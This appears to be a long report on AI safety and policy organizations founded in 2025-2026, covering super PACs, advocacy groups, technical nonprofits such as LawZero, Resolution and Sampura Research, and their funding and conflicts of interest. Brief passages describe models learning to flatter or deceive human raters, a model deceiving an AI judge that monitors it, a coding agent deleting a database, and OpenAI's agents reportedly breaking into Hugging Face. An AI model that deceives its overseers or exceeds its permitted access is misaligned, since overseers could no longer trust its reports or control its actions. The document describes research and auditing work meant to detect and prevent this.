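The ads are another reason to be careful about treating election results as evidence of voters' views on AI. In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto super PACs ran ads that mostly promised to fight the Trump administration and only occasionally alluded to their industries, according to a separate report in Fortune (2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA," Trump's political movement, while another ad called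 a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior."

In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. But people can oppose a data centre because it might raise their electricity bills, without caring whether developers test their models for dangerous abilities. Much of the backlash helped Democrats who talked about local costs, so it is weaker evidence of support for Public First's proposals than the group's leaders suggest.

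Some candidates backed by Leading the Future disagree with it on AI regulation. It spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, called for federal guardrails. The network also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

The donations may still get the network's lobbyists a hearing with these politicians. Fear of a super PAC can also lead legislators to drop bills, an effect that election results don't show. That fear has probably weakened since November, but nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write.

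### Conservative and child-safety groups

The Alliance for a Better Future began with parents and conservative organizations that had campaigned on children's online safety. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, was health secretary of Virginia under a Republican governor. Its chairman, Tim Estes, runs an AI company.

According to its launch announcement, Alliance for a Better Future (2026) planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on advertising and on lobbying in Washington and state capitals. That minimum is about four times what Americans for Responsible Innovation spent in 2024. The announcement did not name any donors, and a plan is weaker evidence of spending than a tax filing.

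The group argues that governments had 20 years to protect children on social media and failed, and that they should not repeat the mistake with chatbots. Its launch video used testimony from parents who say that chatbots harmed their children, in some cases by coaching them to kill themselves. Estes responded to the fear that rules would help China by saying, "We cannot beat China by copying China's values."

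This gives Republican legislators a reason to regulate AI that doesn't depend on predictions about superintelligence. They can support limits on chatbots to protect families, which many of their voters already want. The disadvantage for people who worry about catastrophic risk is that a law on chatbots for children might do nothing about a model that could help someone build a weapon.

The group released a poll in which voters preferred, by 77% to 13%, a candidate who supports safeguards to one who cites China as a reason to oppose restrictions. The wording partly explains the wide margin. The question described the first candidate as wanting to protect the public, especially minors, from harmful content, but it didn't mention jobs or cures for disease as reasons to oppose restrictions. The poll is good evidence that the group has found a popular message, but it doesn't show how many voters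 would accept a particular law once opponents had attacked it.

The Alliance for Secure AI, launched in 2025, also tries to reach conservatives, though it talks more about the dangers of very advanced AI. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist from Texas, runs it. Republican offices have more reason to trust him than to trust the researchers who used to bring these warnings.

### Work on state laws

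State legislatures became more important because Congress had passed little AI legislation. The Secure AI Project, founded in 2025, works mainly on state bills. It helped sponsor SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Nick Beckstead, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, used to run the FTX Future Fund, so the newer groups are less separate from effective altruism than their donors alone would suggest. The project resembles the groups founded in 2023 in its people and its interest in catastrophic risk, and differs from them mostly in where it lobbies.

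A small group can do more in a state capital than in Congress. A state bill needs fewer votes, and the legislator who writes it may have only a few aides and no AI specialist. If a state as large as California passes a law, a developer will probably change what it does everywhere. Leading the Future objects to states having this influence, which is why both sides spent so much on races involving Bores, Wiener and other state legislators.

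### Coalitions of existing groups

More than 50 organizations from technology, research, philanthropy and other fields announced a coalition for "pro-human AI" on 15 September 2026, in Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition's members already existed and had their own staff and budgets. Counting the coalition as a new organization would overstate the field's size, and counting its members as new would overstate it much more.

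A coalition like this can still be useful because a legislator is more likely to notice one letter with 50 signatures than 50 separate letters. But the members have to agree on the text, so they will usually ask for less than the boldest of them want. Each member can also leave without shutting down any of its own operations.

The Alliance for a Better Future is harder to classify because it resembles a coalition. Nine organizations, including the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, have representatives on its policy council. This report counts it as a new organization because it has its own chief executive and spending plan, and could continue if one of the nine left.

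Super PAC networks can also inflate a count. Leading the Future, Think Big, American Mission, Build American AI and Building the Future are in effect one campaign, and Public First uses at least three names. Counting every committee in the election filings would give at least eight new organizations instead of two.

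## Technical nonprofits, startups and testing bodies founded in 2025 and 2026

Some new technical organizations raised more than the campaign groups. In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit that had opened in June, announced a grant of up to $160 million, about twice what Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised by October 2026. In September the Canadian and German governments promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit.

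Most of the other technical organizations from these years are small. Two more new bodies, AVERI and the Youth AI Safety Institute, are hard to classify as either policy or technical organizations.

| Organization | Launched | Founders | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Over US$35 million by August 2025, then up to C$300 million | About 40 (July 2026) |
| Geodesic | 2025 | — | — | 4 (2025) |
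| Softmax | 2025 | Emmett Shear and others | — | 3 (2025) |
| Formation Research | 2025 | — | — | 2 (2025) |
| AVERI | January 2026 | Miles Brundage | $7.5 million at launch | 14 planned |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | 2026 | Common Sense Media | $20 million a year | — |
| Resolution | June 2026 | Geoffrey Irving, Daniel Murfet and others | Up to $160 million | 40 to 80 planned |
| Sampura Research | 2026 | Rishub Jain, Joshua Jacob | $6.5 million, plus $4.2 million pledged | — |
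| RESI | By 2026 | Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, Adam Tauman Kalai | — | — |

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, launched LawZero in June 2025. It had 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In August, a Gates Foundation grant brought the total above $35 million, according to Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (2025).

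LawZero is building what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. Companies train today's chatbots to imitate human writing and then reward them for answers that people approve of. Bengio's team argues that this can teach a model to flatter or deceive people, because both can win approval.

If thousands of people write that a certain diet cures cancer, an ordinary model learns to write the same thing. Scientist AI would record only that people made the claim, then look for the best explanation of why. Its training would never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer, so it would have no reason to shape its answers to get a particular result.

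Scientist AI would probably be used first as a guard on other companies' models. If a coding agent were about to delete a database, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the deletion would cause harm, and block it if that probability was above a set limit.

In July 2026 the team published a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system of this kind. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and that nothing in the training pushes towards that.

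The proof applies only if its conditions hold, and a real neural network may not meet them. An honest predictor could also help someone do harm, for example by correctly explaining how to make a poison. LawZero plans to use a separate safeguard to withhold answers that it rates as too risky, so part of the system's safety would depend on the accuracy of those ratings and not on the proof.

LawZero had about 40 staff by July 2026. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, could see it reaching 100 within a year and eventually well over 300, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). The government money was timely because Bengio had first estimated that the launch funding would run out around December 2026.

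Canada is giving LawZero C$150 million and Germany is giving it €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The money will pay for researchers, a Berlin office and computing power in Canada. LawZero (2026) describes the total as "up to" C$300 million, so it may receive less.

LawZero became a nonprofit to protect itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The Canadian and German governments are now by far its largest known funders. Their ministers praised the project both for safety and for strengthening national control over technology, and these aims could conflict. LawZero's most useful product might be a guard that American companies attach to their own models, which would do little for Canadian or German independence.

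LawZero's managers haven't settled on a product. One of them told Patriquin that the product might be an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. LawZero would then be an AI developer with a strong interest in safety, much like Anthropic, and would no longer count as a technical safety organization.

### Resolution

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. In May 2026 he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit for alignment research. When he left Google DeepMind for the institute, he believed most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside an AI company. He now called that "a bad take," because safety teams in companies tend to pursue a narrow set of ideas.

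The nonprofit opened in June as Sequent and later changed its name to Resolution. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that it brought together researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies how models develop during training. Three of the seven founders came from the institute and four from Timaeus, so Resolution at first added hardly any researchers to the field.

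Resolution aims to find reasons to trust a very advanced AI system before anyone trains it. Companies mostly test a model and fix the problems they find, which gives little evidence of how it will behave in situations nobody tested. Resolution plans to work on several theories at once, and its founders admit that all of them could fail.

One of these is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides and a weaker judge decides who is right. Researchers hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. They may be able to prove that honesty is the best strategy, but the proof is useless if training never leads the systems to that strategy. Timaeus's work on what models learn during training could help with this problem, which is a good reason for the two teams to join.

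Resolution also expects AI models to do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments, which partly explains the size of its budget. The guaranteed part of the grant is $108 million, or $1.35 million per person even if Resolution reaches 80 staff, the top of its two-year target. The other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Models can make subtle mistakes in proofs or choose pointless experiments, and Resolution's founders aren't confident that automated research will work in time.

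Coefficient Giving is providing the whole grant. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet." The full amount would be more than three times what the funder spent on AI safety in 2023. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. A well-known scientist with an ambitious plan evidently has a much easier time raising money than a group like Arkose did.

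Resolution says it will look for other funders once it has results. Until then, one donor's change of mind could end it.

Its size may also hurt smaller groups. Resolution wants experienced researchers, who are already scarce, and doesn't plan to train beginners who need a lot of supervision. Its founders acknowledge both problems and have set aside a small part of the grant to fund work elsewhere. The UK institute has already lost its chief scientist and several members of its alignment team.

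### Sampura Research and its judge

Rishub Jain and Joshua Jacob, both formerly at Google, started Sampura Research in London. NDTV Profit reported in August 2026 that they had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. Sampura's launch post, *Sampura Research*, rounds the total to $11 million and says it comes from Coefficient Giving. Jain had asked Coefficient for a small grant to cover research expenses, and its staff encouraged him to come back with a bigger plan.

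Sampura is building what it calls a judge, a system that decides whether an AI model has behaved correctly and safely. Many companies now use one AI model to check another because human review is slow and expensive. Sampura's judge would combine AI and human review. For example, an AI might read the long record of a coding agent's work, approve the parts it is sure about and send a suspicious step to a person. Sampura also plans a public ranking that compares hybrid, human-only and AI-only judges.

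The case for including people is that they make different mistakes from an AI judge, which may share blind spots with the model it is checking, especially if the two had similar training. But the evidence so far is modest. In a 2024 paper, Jain and colleagues at DeepMind found that people and AI together did better than AI alone, but the gain was so small that some of the team lost interest.

Asking people for help only when the AI judge is unsure also misses cases where a model has successfully deceived the judge, because the judge will be confident. Sampura would need to send people some of the cases that the judge considers easy.

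Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute objected that a general test of judges means little unless it concerns a particular use, just as regulators approve a drug for a particular illness and dose. A reader of the launch post objected that companies could use better judges to make their models more capable as well as safer. Jain and Jacob accept that their ranking may show AI alone to be the best judge of AI, which would still be a useful result.

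### Smaller groups and new companies

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, has an aim similar to Resolution's but takes its method from cryptography. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to do so. For a long time, people invented codes, waited for someone to break them and patched the holes. Then researchers defined exactly what a secure code must do and built codes that provably did it, under stated mathematical assumptions.

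RESI hopes to do the same for AI. This will probably be harder, because cryptographers can say precisely what an eavesdropper must not learn, but nobody has an equally precise definition of a harmless AI system. RESI considers finding such definitions part of its job.

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the other three organizations, which each had four people or fewer. Geodesic works on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Formation Research studies the risk of lock-in, where AI helps make a government or set of values impossible to remove. Softmax, the only company among the new technical organizations here, studies how groups of AI systems can learn to cooperate. One of its founders, Emmett Shear, was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023.

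Investors have put far more into companies that build AI and describe safety as a goal. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites an Economist report that researchers founded 29 new AI laboratories in two years and raised $23 billion for them. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has reportedly raised $8 billion of this, or 50 times Resolution's grant. It aims to build superintelligence, so it is a developer and not a technical safety organization. Counting it as one would make it look as if investors pay for nearly all safety research.

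### AVERI and the Youth AI Safety Institute

Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024. In January 2026 he announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which argues that outsiders should audit the leading AI companies. He complained that these companies "kind of write their own rules," as quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14.

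Brundage and more than 30 other researchers also published a plan for such audits, with four levels. At the first, which is roughly today's practice, outsiders run a few tests with limited access to a model. At the fourth, an audit would be reliable enough for countries to base a treaty on it. Brundage thinks that even without a law, insurers could make companies accept audits by refusing to cover businesses whose AI hasn't been independently checked.

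AVERI doesn't carry out audits itself, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. It tries to set the standards that other auditors would use.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit known for rating films and games for parents, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in 2026 with a budget of $20 million a year. The institute's researchers test AI products by trying to get them to behave badly towards young users, for example by encouraging self-harm. Duffy reported in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that the institute plans to publish guides for parents and standard tests that companies can run on their own products.

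### Which side they belong on

AVERI is best classified as a policy organization. Its research is partly technical, but its main purpose is to change the rules companies follow. The Youth AI Safety Institute is a technical safety organization because it mainly tests products, although it relies on public pressure to get companies to fix them.

It would still be missing from a list like McAleese's, because its work isn't about very advanced AI. It is also part of an older nonprofit's project of rating media for children, so it arguably isn't an entirely new organization.

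These choices affect the comparison between the two sides. Without the two disputed bodies, AVERI and the youth institute, the technical side has seven new organizations from 2025 and 2026. The policy side has nine, made up of seven American campaign and advocacy groups and two smaller bodies on McAleese's list. Sorting the disputed bodies by their main work gives ten policy organizations and eight technical ones. Counting both as technical would give nine on each side, and counting both as policy would give 11 policy organizations and seven technical ones.

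None of these counts is complete, so a lead of two or even four organizations means little.

The choice matters less for technical funding, because Resolution and LawZero have so much more money than the rest. It matters a lot for the funding of policy groups that stay out of elections. The youth institute's yearly budget is almost eight times what Americans for Responsible Innovation spent in 2024, so counting it as policy work would make that work look much better funded, even though the number of lobbyists would be the same.

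### Whether testers can take AI companies' money

The youth institute's funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, which gives it a reason to test them leniently. Apollo has a similar reason to be lenient with the companies it hopes to sell to. The institute might favor its funders without hiding results, for example by choosing tests they are likely to pass.

Common Sense Media says funders will have no say in how the institute works or what it studies. This rule is worth having, but a funder could still leave after a bad rating. The institute could easily replace a company that paid 5% of its budget, but probably not one that paid half. Duffy doesn't give each funder's share of the $20 million.

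Common Sense Media's record is somewhat reassuring, because it had already published critical reviews of AI products and warned that AI companions posed "unacceptable risks" to young people. The institute's standard tests would also let outsiders repeat its work and notice if a funder's product got an undeserved pass. But a company can train its model to pass a test it has seen.

The institute compares itself to independent crash testing of cars. But in the United States, the best-known independent crash tests are funded by insurers, which save money when cars are safer. The equivalent for AI would be an institute funded by insurers or school districts, not by the companies whose products it tests.

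AVERI's conflict of interest is weaker because it doesn't judge particular companies. But unlike METR, it accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage sees these gifts as a sign that people inside the companies want more accountability. He is probably right about most of the donors, since someone who wanted less scrutiny would have little reason to fund AVERI. But many such employees own shares in their employer, and could benefit from a standard that it can afford to meet and a smaller rival can't.

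Another AVERI donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI products. It could gain business if insurers start to require audits.

Testers that refuse company money may still depend on the industry's success. Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Donors who own shares in an AI company could lose money if a tester publishes a damaging report. This conflict is weaker than the one created by direct payment from the company, because the company can't cut off the tester's funding.

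In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that asks each developer to work with an independent auditor. The accord is voluntary, names no auditors and doesn't specify what they should test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. A company could comply by hiring the auditor it expected to be most lenient. AVERI's standards would make that harder if the companies adopted them.

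Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may write their own standards first. They hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would decide who is qualified to audit AI companies, and its planners were still debating whether it should also run tests, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

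Beth Barnes of METR was on a list of possible scientific advisers, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on it. An adviser with her experience could make the standards stricter. But if the companies control the body that approves auditors, an auditor who offends them could lose the right to work for any of them, rather than just losing one client.

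## What the foundings show about money and people

From 2020 to 2022, eight independent policy organizations and 14 technical ones opened. From 2023 to September 2025, the numbers were 16 and 25. Policy foundings grew proportionally more, possibly because founders went where public and political attention was, or where donors were giving. Technical talent may have taken jobs at AI companies, government institutes and startups instead of founding nonprofits. Policy groups may also be cheaper and quicker to start.

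### Public and political attention

The founding dates of the policy organizations track attention to AI well. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) opened weeks after Sam Altman's Senate testimony, and the AI Policy Institute published its first poll that August. When state legislatures took up AI, new groups formed to work on state bills, and the industry launched Leading the Future to fight them.

But most of the attention was on AI in general. In early 2023, only a handful of members of Congress had publicly discussed the loss of human control over AI, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. By mid-2026, 40 members had done so, or about 7% of Congress, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by the head of the Paris group CeSIA. So few politicians were asking for help from founders who worried about catastrophic risk. These founders saw this as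 an opportunity, and their own lobbying probably created some of the later interest.

The essay also puts the doubling time of that number at about five and a half months, which can't be right for the whole period. At that pace, five in early 2023 would have become all 535 members of Congress by spring 2026. An increase from five to 40 is three doublings, or roughly one a year.

Outside Congress, there was still little interest in the founders' main worry. Of 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI, 518 contained the word "cyber," 15 contained "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover." A word search misses groups that describe the same fears in milder terms, and the essay criticizes many think tanks for doing this.

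Attention explains less on the technical side, where foundings had already jumped before ChatGPT.

### Grants

Donors were also giving more, which seems like a good reason to start a policy organization. According to the history of the field posted on LessWrong in July 2026, grants for AI governance rose 46-fold in five years, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $1.5 million in 2020, $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. Technical work got $24.6 million in 2023.

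The series omits 2019, though, when Open Philanthropy awarded $55 million over five years to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Spread evenly, that grant comes to $11 million a year, more than the recorded total for 2022. If it were included, governance funding would have risen from about $12.5 million in 2020 to $29.4 million in 2023, a little more than doubling instead of increasing twelvefold.

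The series probably covers little beyond Open Philanthropy. The two figures in the series for 2023 total $43 million, and Open Philanthropy alone spent about $46 million on AI safety that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $42.3 million in 2023, and most of that money must appear elsewhere in the data.

The history has other gaps. It lists about $1 million in grants for interpretability across all years, which would hardly pay Transluce's 15 people for one year. It lists no grants before 2024 for testing AI models, although Open Philanthropy had supported Apollo Research since June 2023. It also has no separate column for recipients, so nobody can use it to work out how much money reached new organizations.

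Individual cases are better evidence, and in most of them the founder started work before the funding arrived. Eric Gastfriend was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself before Open Philanthropy gave it any money. Volunteers started the Center for AI Policy, and donors from technology and finance backed the AI Policy Institute. All three opened in 2023, just after the field's main donors cut back their giving.

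Foundings of technical organizations don't closely follow grants either. According to the history, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and was about $28 million in 2024. The two figures come from different counting methods, but that probably doesn't explain such a large fall. Independent technical foundings rose from five to 13 over the same years. The earlier grants may have funded some of those founders' training, so they could still have contributed after a delay.

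Grants seem to have had more effect on which groups lasted. ARI got $3 million from Open Philanthropy and grew, while CAIP lost its donors and closed. In 2026 donors also began to shape new organizations before those organizations had done any work, as Coefficient Giving did with Sampura Research and Resolution.

### Government money

According to the LessWrong history, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It lists about $339 million from governments, including $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA and $36.5 million for Canada's AI safety institute. Philanthropy's total over all years is still larger, at about $415 million.

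About three quarters of the government total is budgets ministers have announced, some covering four or five years. Counting these alongside grants that donors have already paid makes governments look more generous than they have been so far.

More than half of the money went to governments' own institutes. That money created jobs for safety researchers but few independent organizations. The largest exception is LawZero, which received its Canadian and German funding after the history's data ended.

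### Where technical talent went

Many people who could have founded nonprofits went to the new institutes, AI companies and startups instead. The UK institute alone had about 50 technical staff by 2025.

Founders could also raise money from investors. The LessWrong history counts about $268 million of venture capital in five companies: Protect AI ($108.5 million), HiddenLayer ($50 million), Goodfire ($50 million), Gray Swan AI ($40 million) and Lakera ($20 million). Goodfire works on interpretability and the others work on security.

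Only a third of that money went to Goodfire and Gray Swan, the two companies founded after ChatGPT. The rest went to companies founded in 2021 and 2022, so it can't explain a later shortage of new nonprofits. But the total leaves out Goodfire's $150 million round of February 2026, which was larger than any of the five amounts included.

Lists of safety organizations also miss many startups. Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* names six venture-funded security startups that launched in 2025. Only one, Virtue AI, is in McAleese's tables. Adding the other five would raise the startup share of technical organizations founded since 2023 from six of 25 to 11 of 30, though some of the five may be better described as ordinary security companies.

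In the discussion of *AI Safety Needs Startups*, one supporter argued that companies give safety work better access to capital and information, and make it easier to build monitoring into sensitive industries. Banks and hospitals already buy software from companies, but may not know how to apply a research paper.

Research on AI safety has grown much faster than the number of organizations that specialize in it. The LessWrong history counted 427 papers on the subject in 2022 and 3,813 in 2025, almost nine times as many. Some authors may just have started calling their existing work "AI safety". Even so, much of the growth must have happened at universities and AI companies, where researchers can publish without starting an organization.

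Yet the number of new technical nonprofits rose by as much after ChatGPT as the number of new policy organizations did. Competition for talent better explains why so many of the technical nonprofits stayed small. Even METR raised money much faster than it hired in 2026.

### Cost and speed

CAIP shows that a policy group can start with few resources. According to Green-Lowe, its first members worked unpaid, and it had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year. He drafted its model law, managed the team and, until October 2024, wrote all its funding applications.

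Technical research usually requires paying for computing power as well as people, an expense that groups writing briefings or organizing protests don't have. At MATS, each fellow's computing budget is larger than the stipend.

Many technical groups also started with little money. Timaeus opened with about $140,000, according to the LessWrong history. That is less than CAIP later spent per employee in a year. Lobbying gets expensive once a group hires people who already know Congress, as ARI did.

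The evidence that policy founders were quicker is weak. In McAleese's tables, neither policy nor technical founders sped up much until 2024. Adding the three Washington groups he missed makes policy founders look quicker, but he may have missed technical groups from 2023 too.

Low costs made it easier for people to found organizations once AI was in the news. But they can't have caused the surge by themselves, because policy groups were just as cheap in 2021, when only two opened.

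### Three researchers for every advocate

CAIP's staff thought far too many new policy organizations had chosen to do research rather than try to persuade officials. In 2025 its director estimated that American AI governance had 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

He spent a few hours on organizations' websites and LinkedIn, sorting people by job title. He counted policy analysts and fellows as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups based on what their colleagues did.

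The count covers only people who seemed to want some kind of AI governance, so it excludes industry lobbyists. It also excludes government employees, most professors and anyone working on technical safety. The director left out Epoch AI's 22 staff, which lowered the ratio. He also left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon, which raised it. If he had counted all ten as advocates, the ratio would have been 3.1.

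Outsiders can't easily check the count. The director kept the list private because some of the organizations prefer to look like ordinary think tanks, though he offered to show it to people with a specific objection.

Some people also do advocacy that their job titles don't reflect. The director calculated that the ratio would fall to about 2.8 if every researcher spent a tenth of the week on advocacy and was half as effective per hour as a professional advocate. A count of policy groups could also miss the advocates who work at technical organizations. A comment on *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* praised Palisade Research for employing Dave Kasten to do advocacy.

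Others have repeated the ratio without counting again. A former CAIP staff member thought five to one was more realistic but gave no supporting figures. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* uses 3.6 to one, and adds that about a fifth of the field's 500 or so non-technical staff worldwide do advocacy. The American count gives the same share, so the worldwide share probably isn't independent evidence.

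The director used a building site to explain why the ratio matters. If a thousand people are building houses, it makes sense for one to work full-time as a surveyor, but two people will finish more houses if they both build. He thought most AI governance papers were even further from the work than the surveyor is. A typical paper might help someone comment on a policy idea, which might help someone else draft a bill, which an advocate could then take to Congress.

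He also found that congressional offices didn't know facts that were already available without new research. In December 2024, people in at least five offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover employees of AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a congressman's district office asked him for material explaining what a data center is.

Unlike carpenters on a building site, advocates compete with one another for the few minutes a year that a congressional staffer can spend on AI, so each additional advocate adds less. Some researchers also reach officials directly, as CSET's analysts do. These objections weaken the director's case for having more advocates than researchers, but they don't justify having three or four times as many researchers as advocates, especially when congressional offices lack the basics.

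### Less than 3% of the money

The claim that advocacy gets under 3% of AI safety funding is less well supported. The former CAIP staff member looked through publicly listed grants and estimated, without totaling them, that less than 2% went to direct advocacy, the kind of lobbying 501(c)(4) groups do. The true share was probably higher, because donors don't publish all their gifts to such groups. The staff member was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the funders gave a best guess of 2.5%.

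The staff member then guessed that AI safety spending came to about $800 million a year, with a range of $400 million to $2 billion. At $800 million, advocacy's share would be about $20 million, but using the ends of both ranges, it could have been anywhere from $4 million to $300 million.

The percentage also depends on what counts as safety spending. The LessWrong history lists about $335 million in grants for 2024 and 2025, or about $170 million a year, and $20 million would be 12% of that yearly figure. Advocacy was probably a small part of the total in 2025, but "under 3%" is much too precise.

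The 2026 elections have almost certainly made the claim out of date. According to NDTV Profit, Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, three times the estimate for all advocacy in a year. Total safety spending would have to be above $2.1 billion for Public First's spending alone to be less than 3% of it.

Much of this money paid for election ads rather than the kind of work CAIP did. Ads may help elect a sympathetic legislator, but someone still has to explain bills to that legislator's staff. Almost a quarter of the money went into the congressional primary that Alex Bores lost. Both AI networks then stayed out of most general election races, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

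The staffing ratio may therefore have hardly changed. To match the 202.5 researchers in the director's count, the field would need about 147 more advocates. At the $160,000 per person that CAIP spent, they would cost $23.5 million a year. Public First's election spending could have paid for them for more than two and a half years.

People in the field seem to have changed their minds about priorities. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders in which advocacy, policy and governance ranked highest. The essay argues that the field has yet to act on this, though its author declares an interest, since CeSIA does this kind of work.

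### How tax rules favour research

Part of the imbalance comes from US tax law. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on every dollar given to charity, a $100,000 gift costs $65,000 if it goes to a research group set up as a 501(c)(3), but the full $100,000 if it goes to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group.

Many donors also can't easily give to a lobbying group. Wealthy Americans often put money into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives them the tax deduction immediately and lets them recommend grants later. These funds often can't give to 501(c)(4) groups, and neither can many foundations or company gift-matching programmes. The former CAIP staff member estimated that these restrictions close off about 38% of American giving. A 501(c)(3) that passes too much money to lobbying groups could lose its own tax status.

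The grants fit these rules. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, excludes 501(c)(4) groups from its AI recommendations, and the staff member found no grants from the Long-Term Future Fund to such groups. The main exception was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supported CAIP, Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety.

But the rules can't explain everything, because a 501(c)(3) may do limited lobbying and may warn the public about AI as much as it likes. Donors who only wanted the tax deduction could have funded far more public campaigning than they did. The staff member also blamed the donors' backgrounds, estimating that the major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. Former researchers may find research proposals easier to judge than advocacy proposals.

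### New sources of money in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund, which for years had backed individuals and very small projects, closed in 2026 because its managers wanted to do other work. They decided not to hand the name to a new team because donors had trusted the managers' own judgment, and they thought a new team should earn its own reputation.

The fund's managers also had reason to leave because it belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that had to worry about its legal position and reputation. Some of the grants that excited the managers most went to individuals, companies or projects close to policy work, and these took the most time and carried the most legal risk. The fund's leader had gradually begun to avoid proposals that would be awkward for the charity.

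Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, makes small grants to early projects on powerful AI and accepts applications at any time. The old fund's managers distribute up to three quarters of its remaining money, mostly through a new scheme called Lightcone Commons. The rest goes to the successor as starting money.

In Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects, and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow and how closely. If several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The first round was expected to pay out $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds about every three months. Companies and 501(c)(4) groups can apply, so a new group like CAIP could seek funding alongside research projects.

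This gives a founder more places to apply, but the money still comes partly from the same people. The named donors to the first round include Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who together funded most of the field's grants before ChatGPT. Still, a founder whom one evaluator dislikes may do better with another, which is an improvement on having three funders with similar views.

The larger change may come from employees of AI companies. The old fund's leader wrote that other funders were trying to work out how to spend billions of dollars of these employees' charitable money. The leader thought the harder problem was noticing good ideas that others had overlooked, and doubted that a shortage of people to read applications was the main obstacle.

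If the employees give through donor-advised funds, the tax rules will push their money towards research too. Some organizations will refuse their money, as METR already does.

### Where the founders came from

The table groups founders by what they did before, or by their best-known earlier job if they had several. It includes only people whose careers are on public record, so well-known founders are overrepresented.

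| Earlier work | Policy founders | Technical founders |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Miles Brundage (AVERI) | Beth Barnes (METR), Tom McGrath (Goodfire), Rishub Jain and Joshua Jacob (Sampura Research) |
| Universities | None found | Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann (Transluce), Yoshua Bengio (LawZero) |
| Government or elected office | Brad Carson (ARI) | Geoffrey Irving (Resolution) |
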